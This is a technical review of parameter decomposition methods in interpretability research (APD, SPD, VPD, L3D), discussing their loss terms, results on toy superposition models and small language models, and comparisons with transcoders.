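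The researchers saw signs of this in some VPD decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along its read direction and another when they pointed strongly the opposite way. It can be impossible to separate such computations by splitting the subcomponent. If the two sets of activations are exact opposites, x and −x, any matrix that gives zero for one also gives zero for the other, so no piece can act on only one of them. The researchers therefore warned the language model that labelled their subcomponents, as part of its instructions, that positive and negative readings may have different roles.

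### VPD's penalty on frequent use

To separate mechanisms that share a rank-one matrix, VPD charges more per use for subcomponents that are used often:

L_frequency-minimality = (1/BT) Σ_l Σ_c Σ_b,t |g|^p log₂(1 + Σ_b′,t′ |g|^p)

Here g is the importance of subcomponent c of matrix l on one token, B is the number of texts in a batch and T the number of tokens in each. The sum inside the logarithm runs over the whole batch. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on n tokens and 0 on the rest, it adds n log₂(1 + n) to the total, before the division by BT.

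A subcomponent used on 8 tokens therefore adds 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 to the frequency penalty. Two subcomponents, each used on 4 tokens, together add 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6. Splitting lowers the frequency penalty but leaves the importance penalty at 8. In the example with 64 circuits, if each is active once in a batch, the frequency penalty is about 203 for the eight merged matrices and 64 for the 64 separate ones.

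The frequency penalty gives only a weak incentive to split a subcomponent. When VPD was applied to the language model, this penalty had half the weight of the importance penalty, and each batch contained 32,768 tokens. Suppose a subcomponent is used on 1% of those tokens, or 328, and holds two mechanisms that are each needed on half of the 328. Splitting it lowers the combined penalty by about 10%. But if both mechanisms are needed on more than about 9% of the tokens that need either, the merged version has the lower penalty. The frequency penalty can therefore separate two such mechanisms only if they are seldom needed together.

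The frequency penalty also favours splitting real mechanisms into narrow pieces, since two halves that are each used half as often incur a smaller total penalty than the whole. As with feature splitting, only the ablation tests prevent this. If those tests are too weak, a stronger frequency penalty could make components look more specialised than any mechanism in the network.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the formula mostly by trial and error, but they also give an argument for the logarithm. A computer stores each subcomponent with limited precision, which introduces a small error every time the network uses it. To keep the total error below a fixed limit, the error per use must shrink as the number of uses, n, grows. The number of bits needed therefore grows with the logarithm of n, and counting those bits at every use gives a description length that grows roughly as n log₂ n. The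 argument assumes that all subcomponents are about equally sensitive to such errors.

They report that setting the coefficient too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents with too many unrelated uses. They found the penalty adequate in practice but aren't confident it is the best choice.

### Small is not the same as understandable

All of these measures concern the size of a component or how often the network needs it. VPD doesn't directly train for components that a person can understand.

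To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection. They showed a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to pick out the odd one. The intruder should be easy to find if the other passages have something obvious in common. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's activations, and better than transcoders trained on the network's final output. These scores ignore importances below 0.1, and VPD did much worse when they were included. The researchers defend the cut-off by arguing that it hardly changes predictions. The model's loss was 2.94 when it ran with only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero, and 2.95 when the threshold was raised to 0.1. That defence is reasonable, but the cut-off also means that the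 good scores apply only to the clearer uses of each subcomponent.

The test also covers only the inputs. A subcomponent could respond only to passages about football and still do something to them that nobody understands. A subcomponent with a simple role may also fail the test if that role isn't visible in the words. For example, two query subcomponents in the language model tend to activate just after the first token of a text, whatever the text is about. The automatic labels didn't capture this pattern. They were produced by giving a language model up to 30 example passages for each subcomponent and asking for an eight-word label.

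*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) applies a stricter test. It takes a single weight, the smallest possible piece of a network, and tests whether one short description can identify when that weight matters. Two of the four models studied were weight-sparse transformers, trained so that about 98% or 99% of their weights were zero, and the other two were ordinary dense models. The tests covered only nonzero weights in the MLP layers.

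They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for recognising those positions, each with a one-line description. To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule applied. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.001. If restoring it where the rule applies undoes 0.0009 of this increase, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 0.0001, the rule accounts for nearly all of the weight's effect and scores 0.9. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would recover the weight's full effect without describing where the weight matters.

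Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that 12 to 31% of a sparse transformer's weights have a single short description of this kind. For example, one weight in a model trained on children's stories mattered mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted". In their strictest test, a description also had to hold reliably on ten more stretches of text. The rates in that test were 15% and 9.6% for the two sparse models, and 1.5% and 0.4% for the two dense ones.

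A single weight is the smallest possible component, yet hardly any weight in an ordinary dense network has a short description that holds up under testing. Measurement may explain part of the gap, because few weights in the dense models have a large effect on their own and very small effects are hard to tell from noise. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed. Even among the weights with the largest effects, where noise is less of a problem, only about a quarter passed the strictest test.

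The researchers see an advantage in working with the weights as trained, because a learned decomposition may reflect the pressures of its own training objective. But this is attractive only for models trained to be sparse. For dense models, their results support looking for better units, and they hope to apply the same scoring to such units once the field finds them. This scoring would be a harder test for VPD's subcomponents than intruder detection, because a description would have to account for a subcomponent's effect as well as the kind of text it responds to.

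Rank can also be a poor guide to how complicated a component's computation is. Suppose an MLP layer has 3,072 ReLU neurons with different biases. One rank-one subcomponent reads a single number from the input and sends a multiple of it to every neuron, and another combines the neurons' outputs into a single number. Each neuron can switch on at a different input value, so the two subcomponents can compute a curve with up to 3,072 bends. Two other rank-one subcomponents of the same matrices might only double a positive number. All four subcomponents have the same rank, and the two pairs receive the same penalties if the network needs them equally often.

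Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that VPD optimises for a short description of the weights an input needs only as a stand-in for the goal, a short description of the computation those weights perform. They describe the rank limit and the frequency penalty as one possible set of proxies, which may fail in ways nobody has noticed yet. They say they have no principled, general-purpose measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and that finding one is an open problem.

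## Results on toy models with known mechanisms

A toy model is a small network trained on a task simple enough that researchers can work out the network's mechanisms before they decompose it. They can then compare the decomposition with the answer they expect, which nobody can do for a language model. However, researchers still have to infer the expected answer by reasoning about the network, and they later changed their minds about it for the most informative of these models.

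### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues decomposed two versions of the toy model of superposition from the earlier examples, one with 5 features and 2 hidden dimensions and the other with 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions. In both, they expected one component per feature, containing that feature's column of the weight matrix W.

To score the result, they compared each column of W with the same column of every component and kept the highest cosine similarity. They then averaged these values over all the columns. A score of 1 means that for every column of W, some component has a matching column that points in exactly the same direction. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same score for SPD and added two versions of the model with an extra matrix in the middle:

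| Model | Parts expected for W | APD score | SPD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 5 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 40 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, identity matrix added | 5 | mechanisms not found | 1.000 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, identity matrix added | 40 | mechanisms not found | 1.000 |

A decomposition can get a high score without splitting W at all. If its only component were equal to W, each column of that component would match W perfectly and the score would be 1.

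SPD can't score well this way, because all the nonzero columns of a rank-one matrix lie along one line. The five columns in the small model point in five different directions, so matching them takes at least five subcomponents. But a subcomponent could contain some weight in a second column without lowering the score, so the plots of the individual subcomponents are better evidence. Of the 20 subcomponents SPD had available for the small model, five each learned one column and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

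The scores also don't show how much tuning each method needed. Braun and colleagues describe APD as very brittle on the small model. They got it to work by calculating attributions from the network built out of the components instead of from the target model, a change that didn't help in other models. They suspect the cause was interference, which is strong when five features share two dimensions. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result with different random seeds.

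This model is an easy test of whether mechanisms add up to the weights, because each entry of W belongs to exactly one column, and so to exactly one mechanism. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, consider it highly unlikely that the circuits of real models are separated this way. A network whose circuits shared no weights could hold far fewer circuits than one whose circuits overlapped.

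### An identity matrix in the middle

The extra matrix in the SPD paper is the identity I, which copies the hidden activations unchanged. The model becomes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

and computes the same function as before. It tests for feature splitting, which here would mean a separate copying step for each feature.

Bushnaq and colleagues expected one subcomponent for each column of W, as before. For I, they expected as many rank-one subcomponents as there are hidden dimensions, the fewest that can sum to it, and they expected nearly every input to need all of them. That makes 5 + 2 = 7 subcomponents for the small model and 40 + 10 = 50 for the large one. SPD found the expected number in both models, and the remaining subcomponents had almost no weight.

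For the identity matrix, only the number of pieces is informative, since other axes would have divided the copying step equally well.

APD didn't find the mechanisms in this model. One likely difficulty is that it fixes the average number of components per input. Nearly every input needs the identity, while only a few inputs need any particular column, so an input needs one more component than it has features.

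### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues built the next model to test whether APD could separate computations that share neurons. It has 100 input features with values from −1 to 1. A fixed random matrix assigns each feature a direction of length 1 in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. A single MLP layer with 50 ReLU neurons reads from this stream through a matrix W_in and adds its results back through a matrix W_out. The transpose of the random matrix then converts the stream into 100 outputs. Training rewards the network for making each output equal to

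y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i)

The residual stream can carry x_i to the output directly, so the MLP's intended job is to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

A simple solution would give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this, which suggested that it was sharing its neurons among all 100 functions. The researchers chose such a wide stream because narrower ones caused more interference and made the network perform worse. They called the phenomenon "compressed computation" because they suspected that it might differ from true computation in superposition but couldn't establish this.

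To see which neurons compute a function, the researchers multiplied each neuron's weight for reading feature i by its weight for writing to output i. A neuron that reads the feature with weight 0.5 and writes to the output with weight 0.4 contributes 0.2. They expected each mechanism to use the same neurons that the target model uses for one function.

APD learned 100 components that roughly fitted this description, apart from the shrinkage discussed earlier. Braun and colleagues then tested whether components were irrelevant to features they didn't appear to be involved in. On an input with only feature 42 active, they repeatedly removed half the components at random. The output hardly changed when they kept the component for feature 42, but it changed a great deal when they removed that one too.

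The same difference appeared on ordinary inputs. However, removing supposedly unrelated components sometimes raised the error noticeably, because some components also contained part of a second feature's function.

### Two answers for the output matrix

SPD's result for W_in agreed with APD's. SPD found 100 subcomponents, each needed for one feature. These used nearly the same neurons in nearly the same proportions as the target model.

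The two methods decomposed W_out differently. APD had divided it into 100 parts, roughly one per feature. SPD found 50 subcomponents, and every input with a single active feature used all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as one component of rank 50 that contains the whole matrix. Before running SPD, they had thought either result was possible.

Both methods trained their parts to add up to the same matrix, so the sum is no reason to prefer either decomposition. APD's decomposition had also done fairly well when Braun and colleagues removed random halves of its components. Doubt about it arose only when another method produced a different one.

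Which decomposition is better depends largely on how much error we tolerate. Suppose only feature 42 is active. The neurons that respond to it also serve other functions, so the model sends small unwanted amounts to many of the other 99 outputs. If the decomposition has to reproduce those amounts, a split by output feature needs nearly all of its 100 parts, while the block needs only its 50 rank-one pieces. If the decomposition may ignore them, the split by feature needs just one part, while the block still needs 50.

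Bushnaq and colleagues now believe that APD's answer was wrong because k was poorly chosen. A rough calculation supports this. With k = 1.28, APD could use about 328 components for a batch of 256 inputs. About 63% of inputs contain at least one feature, so a separate component for W_out would use about 162 of the 328, leaving 166 for roughly 256 active features. If each active feature needs its own component, APD could not also use a separate one for W_out and had to divide W_out among the components for individual features.

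Some of Bushnaq and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They report that the neuron contributions in SPD's decomposition match the target model much more closely than APD's did. But they calculated SPD's contributions by combining one piece of W_in with the whole of W_out, whereas Braun and colleagues had combined the W_in and W_out parts of the same APD component. SPD's contributions therefore use the target's output matrix almost unchanged, and half of the match follows from the requirement that the components sum to the target's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that SPD's importances show no sign of the secondary features that were a problem for APD. This is good evidence for SPD's treatment of W_in but weak evidence about W_out.

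They also point out that SPD's result fits the predictions of a then-unpublished mathematical framework for computation in superposition. Bushnaq explained in an online discussion of the paper that if a network gave each circuit its own way of writing a result back into the residual stream, it would add a lot of noise for little benefit, so the best use of W_out is often as a single linear map. Bushnaq had assumed the opposite until Linda Linsefors, later a coauthor of the VPD paper, pointed out the mistake.

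The theoretical argument makes SPD's answer the more plausible of the two. But the researchers settled on that answer as the expected one only after SPD had produced it, so we can't also count W_out as a case where SPD recovered a known answer.

### Computation spread over several layers

Braun and colleagues also trained a network on the same task with its 50 neurons split evenly between two MLP layers. Computing a single function now used neurons in both layers, and they wanted APD to put those neurons in one component. They started with 200 components so that 100 could die during training. APD mostly succeeded, but it made more mistakes than in the single-layer model. In particular, more components contained two functions instead of one.

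SPD divided each layer's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each feature. All 50 subcomponents of the two output matrices were active for every feature, so Bushnaq and colleagues again counted them as a single component, now spread over two layers. A network with 102 features and 51 neurons in three layers of 17 gave the same pattern, with 102 input mechanisms and one output block of rank 51. APD had struggled with any network of more than two layers because it was so sensitive to its settings.

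SPD's results for these networks depended on the random seed, which wasn't the case for the toy model of superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that some random starting points may be unfavourable. Checking the sum would not identify a bad seed, since every run trains its subcomponents towards the same total. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' neuron contributions were also slightly but consistently larger than the target model's. The researchers didn't know why, but mention poorly chosen settings as a possible cause.

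The claim that SPD found mechanisms across layers also needs some qualification, because the researchers had to join the pieces that the same feature activates themselves. This is reasonable when each feature is known to have one function. It is less secure for the output matrices, because two separate mechanisms that every input needs would look exactly like one mechanism of higher rank.

### Whether the sum permits only two outcomes

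The results for the output matrix led to a broader objection in the LessWrong discussion of the SPD paper. A commenter couldn't see how the method achieved anything, and blamed the faithfulness loss. The commenter argued that when a matrix acts on sparse features, a decomposition that must add up to the matrix can recover the features only if they form an exact basis, meaning there are no more features than dimensions. Otherwise, the commenter said, it returns the whole linear map.

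A small example shows the reasoning. Take two features in a plane, with directions e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0.6, 0.8). They overlap, but we can still read them separately. The direction d₁ = (1, −0.75) gives 1 for e₁ and 0 for e₂, and d₂ = (0, 1.25) gives 0 for e₁ and 1 for e₂. Any matrix W with two columns is then the sum of two rank-one parts, one for each feature:

W = (We₁)d₁ᵀ + (We₂)d₂ᵀ

This no longer works if we add a third feature in the same plane with its own direction. To read one feature without picking up the other two, a vector would have to be perpendicular to two non-parallel vectors, and the only such vector in a plane is zero. So the features can't have separate parts that add up to W and don't interfere with each other.

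The commenter's rule fits the toy results well. The 100 features entering W_in have independent directions in 1,000 dimensions, so W_in can always be split exactly into 100 parts. W_out receives activations from only 50 neurons. Each feature produces one activation pattern when it is positive and another when it is negative, which makes about 200 patterns in 50 dimensions. SPD left W_out whole. It also left the identity matrix whole, which received five features in two dimensions.

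Bushnaq replied that the rule doesn't account for nonlinearities. SPD should return the whole map if the network uses the matrix as a single linear map. But if ReLUs follow the matrix and aren't always on, some parts of the matrix may be unnecessary on a given input, because they affect only neurons that are off.

In the five-feature model, for example, the read-out matrix Wᵀ receives five features in two dimensions, so no linear map can separate them. But as shown earlier, the bias and the ReLU remove the unwanted responses, so each feature needs only one row of Wᵀ.

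Later in the discussion, the commenter proposed that SPD can't split a matrix into more useful parts than the larger of its two dimensions. The example above stays within this limit, which is five because Wᵀ has five rows and two columns. Bushnaq expected that SPD could exceed the limit but acknowledged that none of the paper's toy models showed this directly. His evidence was a preliminary decomposition of one matrix in a tiny language model, which had produced many more live subcomponents than the limit allows.

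The later VPD run had about 10,000 live subcomponents in 24 matrices, an average of about 420 per matrix. Each matrix has at least 768 rows and 768 columns, so the average is below the limit, but individual matrices could still be above it if the subcomponents are unevenly distributed.

The commenter's other main objection, mentioned earlier, was that circuits in superposition should add up to more than the network's weights. Bushnaq answered that they do add up to the weights in the existing theory, and that attempts to find a general theory without this property had failed. Superposition lets a network have more feature directions than activation dimensions, but not more independent circuits than weights, because each circuit must have its own direction in the much larger parameter space.

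The disagreement was partly about terminology, since the commenter later said that "superposition" in the original objection should have read "compressed computation". But they still disagreed about what a good decomposition of an output matrix would look like. The commenter wanted SPD to split W_out into groups of subcomponents, one group for the results of each computation, and took its failure to do so as a sign that something was wrong. Every MLP output matrix in a transformer also has a linear route to the final scores through the residual stream, so the commenter expected SPD to have the same trouble throughout a language model. Bushnaq thought that splitting one linear map into a part for each feature would be a mistake.

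It is unclear how often trained networks satisfy the assumption behind the weight sum, because the theory doesn't show that gradient descent produces circuits that do. In the toy models that satisfy it most clearly, each weight belongs to only one mechanism, so the problem of shared weights doesn't arise. When several inputs feed one ReLU neuron, removing one input's contribution can change whether the neuron responds to another. The contributions all work independently only if the weights are arranged in a special way.

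A more decisive test comes from a question in the discussion. Suppose an MLP layer recognises more known pairs of words than the residual stream has dimensions, and writes a particular vector for each pair. Bushnaq's first thought was that W_in should then have one component for each pair. Finding these components in a trained network with a known list of pairs would count strongly against the commenter's rule, while finding a single block would support it.

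### What the hundred-function model computes

The disagreement about W_out rested on the assumption that the network really computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues, 2025) found that the network's apparent advantage comes from something else.

The cause is the fixed random matrix that places the features in the residual stream. The 100 directions are nearly perpendicular, but two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03 or −0.03. If feature 42 has a strength of 1, the stream also adds about that much to each of the other 99 outputs, where the training labels are exactly zero. Besides computing ReLUs, the MLP can lower its error by cancelling these stray amounts.

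If W_E is the matrix that places features in the stream and W_U its transpose, the labels in effect ask the MLP to produce

ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_U W_E

M is an unintended mixing matrix. Its diagonal entries are zero because each feature's direction has length 1, and its off-diagonal entries are the small inner products with their signs reversed. Their combined effect is considerable. When one feature has strength 1, the squared errors at the other 99 outputs add up to about 0.1, compared with 1 for failing to compute the feature's own ReLU.

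Bhagat and colleagues separated the ReLU part of the task from the mixing part, which let them change the size of M. The network's advantage over the simple solution grew with M and vanished when they removed M. The network has 50 neurons, and their learned directions were concentrated in the subspace associated with the top 50 eigenvalues. The network beats the simple solution by exploiting the mixing, so there is little reason to think that it has learned a general way to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. Stefan Heimersheim, who supervised the project, had helped to develop both APD and this test.

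The result makes this model a weaker test of parameter decomposition, though it doesn't show that SPD decomposed the network incorrectly. SPD's 100 input subcomponents match how the network treats the 100 features. But because the features enter in independent directions, an exact split of this kind exists for any W_in, whatever the neurons compute. Finding such a split is therefore weak evidence that SPD can separate computations that share neurons, which is what the model was built to test.

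The commenter in the LessWrong discussion added that the network couldn't learn to arrange its features better, because the random matrix stayed fixed during training. A real language model can adjust its embeddings so that related features interfere in useful ways. Bushnaq doubted that interference could be useful in general but agreed that the toy model wasn't as good a test as the developers had hoped.

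A better test of whether SPD and VPD can recover overlapping circuits would be a trained network that does compute in superposition. Until recently, the known examples were all designed by hand. More recent work suggests that a network trained on compressed computation with a different loss function probably computes in superposition too.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which Chrisman and colleagues published between APD and SPD, looks for directions in parameter space without requiring them to sum to the network's weights. We can use it to ask how much a method can recover without this constraint.

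For each input, L3D picks another input at random and uses its output as a reference. It then calculates how the difference between the two outputs would change if each weight changed slightly, which gives a gradient with one entry per weight. L3D learns a set of low-rank directions such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximately rebuilds the gradient for any input. Its error is the size of the part left over, divided by the size of the whole gradient.

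On the five-feature model of superposition, L3D found five rank-one directions, almost perfectly parallel to the five columns. The sum constraint is therefore not necessary for finding these mechanisms. However, L3D scales every direction to length 1, and the sign of each direction is arbitrary. A direction shows which weights work together for a feature, but not how much of each weight belongs to it, so we can't add up the directions to see what part of the network they leave out.

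In return, L3D measures an error that the sum constraint would not reveal. This error was 19% for the five-feature model, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are active together. It was 6.4% for a larger model with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs. Each output of that model was a different weighted sum of the inputs, with weights chosen at random between 0 and 3.

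The larger model is also a better test of overlapping mechanisms, because all ten features share the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. L3D found one direction for each feature, and estimates of the original weighted sums based on these directions agreed closely with the true values (r² = 0.92). If we applied the SPD paper's reasoning about W_out here, the shared output matrix would probably count as one block. L3D can give each feature its own overlapping share of the matrix because the shares don't have to add up to it.

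Another model had 30 features that were active in groups of five, so each mechanism should have rank five. L3D found a direction for each group and left two spare directions unused. But rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients almost as well as rank-five ones, so the reconstruction error gave little indication of the mechanisms' true rank. This would be a serious problem in a language model, where nobody knows the rank beforehand.

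The hardest toy model computed the squares of five features with four hidden layers of ten neurons. L3D again found one direction for each feature, but with an error of 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to a setting, the same in every experiment, that allowed each input only half a direction on average. When they gave L3D three directions instead of five, it represented three of the features and omitted the others. With 10 or 15 directions the error fell, and each direction still corresponded to a single feature.

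The researchers also changed the networks' weights along individual directions, which mostly affected the outputs for the relevant feature. In the five-feature model, they could switch a feature off completely. In the squaring model, large changes began to affect other features too, though much less than the intended one. L3D shares the weakness of APD's gradient estimates, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that removing a whole mechanism will have the predicted effect. Bushnaq and colleagues contrast this with SPD, which tests removals directly.

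Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on parts of two real networks. In one attention block of a small model trained on children's stories, 100 directions left an error of 40%, but most still seemed to correspond to recognisable patterns, such as predicting "a" after "Once upon". In a block of an image classifier, the error was only 23%, but many directions were harder to interpret at first sight. The share of the gradient that a decomposition explains is evidently a poor guide to how understandable its parts are. The researchers suggest studying the unexplained share, as others have done with the errors of sparse autoencoders.

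### From toy models to language models

Toy models are most useful for finding faults. When APD couldn't handle an identity matrix or a third layer, there was little point in trying it on a language model, which has many layers and probably many steps that nearly every input needs. Toy models can also show that a measure of success is misleading, since we can construct a wrong decomposition and check whether it still scores well.

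Success on a toy model is harder to interpret. SPD's random masks, for example, worked on many toy models but proved too weak for language models. Toy models lack much of what makes language models difficult to decompose. They have few features, most of which appear equally often and independently of one another. None of the networks that APD and SPD decomposed in these experiments has an attention layer. In the hundred-function model, the 1,000-dimensional stream carries 100 features, whereas a language model's stream probably carries many more features than it has dimensions. If so, the feature directions could not all be linearly independent, and an exact split of W_in would no longer be possible in the same way.

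Because the researchers knew the toy models' mechanisms, they could adjust the settings until the expected parts appeared, and they knew which subcomponents to group together. The method's results vary with the random seed, so in a model with unknown mechanisms they would have had to choose among several decompositions that all add up to the same weights.

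## Results on language models

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a language model, so researchers have to judge a decomposition indirectly. They measure how well the network predicts text when it runs on only the selected parts, and they edit individual parts to see whether the effects match the explanation.

### SPD on small transformers

The first test in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025) used a toy transformer with two attention layers, one head each, and no MLP. Each sequence contained random tokens and a special marker, which appeared once at a random place and once at the end. The model had to predict the token that had followed the first marker. This takes two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker receives the information that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies it.

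SPD recovered this circuit. It found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix, active mainly at the expected positions. The second value matrix had 11 subcomponents, about five of them active at a time. The researchers explain that this matrix needs more than one direction because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to copy.

The subcomponents summed to the original weights with a mean squared error of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the selected ones gave almost exactly the right output. But the attention pattern in the first layer differed from the original, with a KL divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer. The difference may lie at positions that don't affect the answer. Still, a nearly exact sum and a correct output did not ensure that the selected subcomponents reproduced every intermediate step.

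The researchers then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using just two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP layer were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one was active only on "Woods".

To test these, they edited the original model. For a subcomponent that reads direction v and writes direction u, both scaled to length 1, they replaced the weight matrix W with

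W − (uᵀWv) uvᵀ

The number uᵀWv measures how strongly W connects v to u, and the edit sets it to zero. Suppressing the Bryant directions made "basketball" much less likely and hardly affected the golf sentence. Suppressing the Woods direction did the reverse. The edited model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the edit removed the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

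This is good evidence that the directions matter for these facts, but it isn't evidence about the sum, because the edit uses only a subcomponent's directions and takes the strength of the connection from W.

The experiments also left out the hardest test, which is how well the decomposition withstands adversarial ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that no earlier application of SPD had measured this. Training also included a loss that used the importances themselves as masks, which has the weakness described earlier. The count of 96 is also slightly misleading, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends equally to every position. The researchers acknowledge this and therefore don't compare the size of their decomposition with the results of pruning methods.

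### VPD on a complete small model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters on The Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. VPD decomposed the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings.

Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, 9,972 were live at the end, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. The model used an average of 205 of these per token, or 2.1%. Layer 1 (counting from 0) had 848 live subcomponents and used about 19 per token, while the last layer had 3,472 and used 92.

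The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 24 × 768 = 18,432, so the 205 rank-one pieces used on one token are about 1.1% of what a complete description of the matrices could require. The description of one token is therefore much shorter than the network, but the full set of subcomponents isn't necessarily shorter. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to specify in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the live ones together take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices.

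The researchers measured what a selection leaves out by running the network on different sets of subcomponents, always without the Delta component, and recording its prediction loss. They also converted each loss into "pretraining compute recovered", the percentage of the original training run that the target model had completed when it first reached the same loss. The run lasted 100,000 steps, so a score of 11.8% means the reduced network predicts text about as well as the target model did after 11,800 steps.

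| Weights in use | Loss | Rise in loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

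A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 6.7% for the correct next token, and a loss of 2.94 corresponds to about 5.3%.

The degradation looks larger in compute than in loss because models learn fastest at the start of training. Most of the run goes into small later improvements, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large share of the run's compute. The measure probably overstates the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.94, because the target model's learning rate fell gradually over the whole run, and a shorter run with its own complete schedule would probably have needed less.

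Few other results are available for comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues cite one, in which researchers recovered 10% when they replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents. VPD's scores look good beside that, since it decomposes every layer, but GPT-4 is much larger, and the two training runs may have used computation with different efficiency.

### Missing weights or a wrong choice

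In the table, leaving out the Delta component raises the loss by 0.01, because the learned subcomponents don't quite add up to the original weights. Removing every subcomponent with an importance of 0 raises it by another 0.22. Missing weights therefore account for roughly 4% of the total rise of 0.23, and the choice of which subcomponents to use accounts for roughly 96%.

Each loss could be off by up to 0.005 because of rounding, so the first gap could be as large as 0.02. Even then, missing weights would account for less than 9% of the total, or at most about 7% if we use the importances as masks instead. Missing weights account for more when we measure by compute recovered, at 17.6 of the 88.2 percentage points lost, or about a fifth. On either measure, most of the residue comes from the choice of components.

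The division also depends on the order of the steps. These figures come from removing Delta while all the other subcomponents are still present. Delta might matter more or less in a network already reduced to the selected subcomponents.

The second gap is between the network with all its subcomponents and the network with only the "important" ones, which differ only in the subcomponents that VPD gave an importance of exactly 0. VPD is supposed to give that value only to subcomponents whose removal makes no difference. But the subcomponents that received it together reduce the loss by 0.22, so they help predict text.

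Random masks keep the unneeded subcomponents at half strength on average, and the resulting loss is about halfway between the values for keeping them all and removing them all. We would expect this if thousands of subcomponents each made a tiny contribution. However, a few large omissions on some tokens could produce a similar average, and random masks also weaken subcomponents with an importance between 0 and 1.

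The first gap is small partly because the researchers set the penalty on Delta high enough to make it small. For new models, they advise raising the penalty tenfold at a time until the loss with all subcomponents present nearly matches the target model's. In this run, the penalty's coefficient was 10 million. At the end of training, the mean squared entry of Delta was 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, which, multiplied by the coefficient, contributed about 24.0 of the total training loss of 24.6. A stronger penalty can nearly always make the sum more accurate, but closing the second gap would require VPD to mark more subcomponents as used or find better ones.

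### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. They replaced all four MLP layers with the reconstructions from each method and measured how much the loss rose. VPD raised the loss less at any given level of sparsity. This held whether they measured sparsity by the used parts per matrix, the used parts per MLP layer, or the total parameters in the used parts.

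The methods were trained differently, though. VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output, which is also what this test measures, whereas the transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder.

For a fairer test, the researchers trained new transcoders on the final output. They then had to choose each transcoder's input. It could receive the original model's activations, which contain no errors from earlier transcoders, or the modified model's activations, in which those errors accumulate. The researchers could also replace only one layer at a time.

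VPD's clear lead disappeared. When per-layer transcoders received clean inputs in both training and testing, the loss rose by as little as 0.18. With accumulated errors in both, the smallest rise was 0.32. The rise for VPD was between 0.32 and 0.42 under all three arrangements. (This is larger than the 0.23 in the table above, which covers the attention matrices as well, so the two measurements must have differed in some other way.)

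But the transcoders did very badly when the test conditions differed from those in training. Those trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when errors accumulated, and those trained with accumulated errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs. Per-layer transcoders trained one at a time were the most robust. They raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 individually and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were used together.

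Suppose, for example, that the first transcoder's output is always 1 too low. A second transcoder trained on that output can learn to add 1, which makes the final output right. If we then restore the original first layer, the second transcoder still adds 1, and the final output is wrong. The second transcoder has learned to correct an error that the original network never made, so it is a poor description of the layer it replaces.

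Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons for VPD's stability. Its subcomponents stay within the original architecture, so any selection of them performs part of the layer's own computation. VPD is also trained with random subsets of matrices masked, under conditions much like those in all three tests. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two factors, and transcoders trained on a mixture of clean and faulty inputs might also become more stable.

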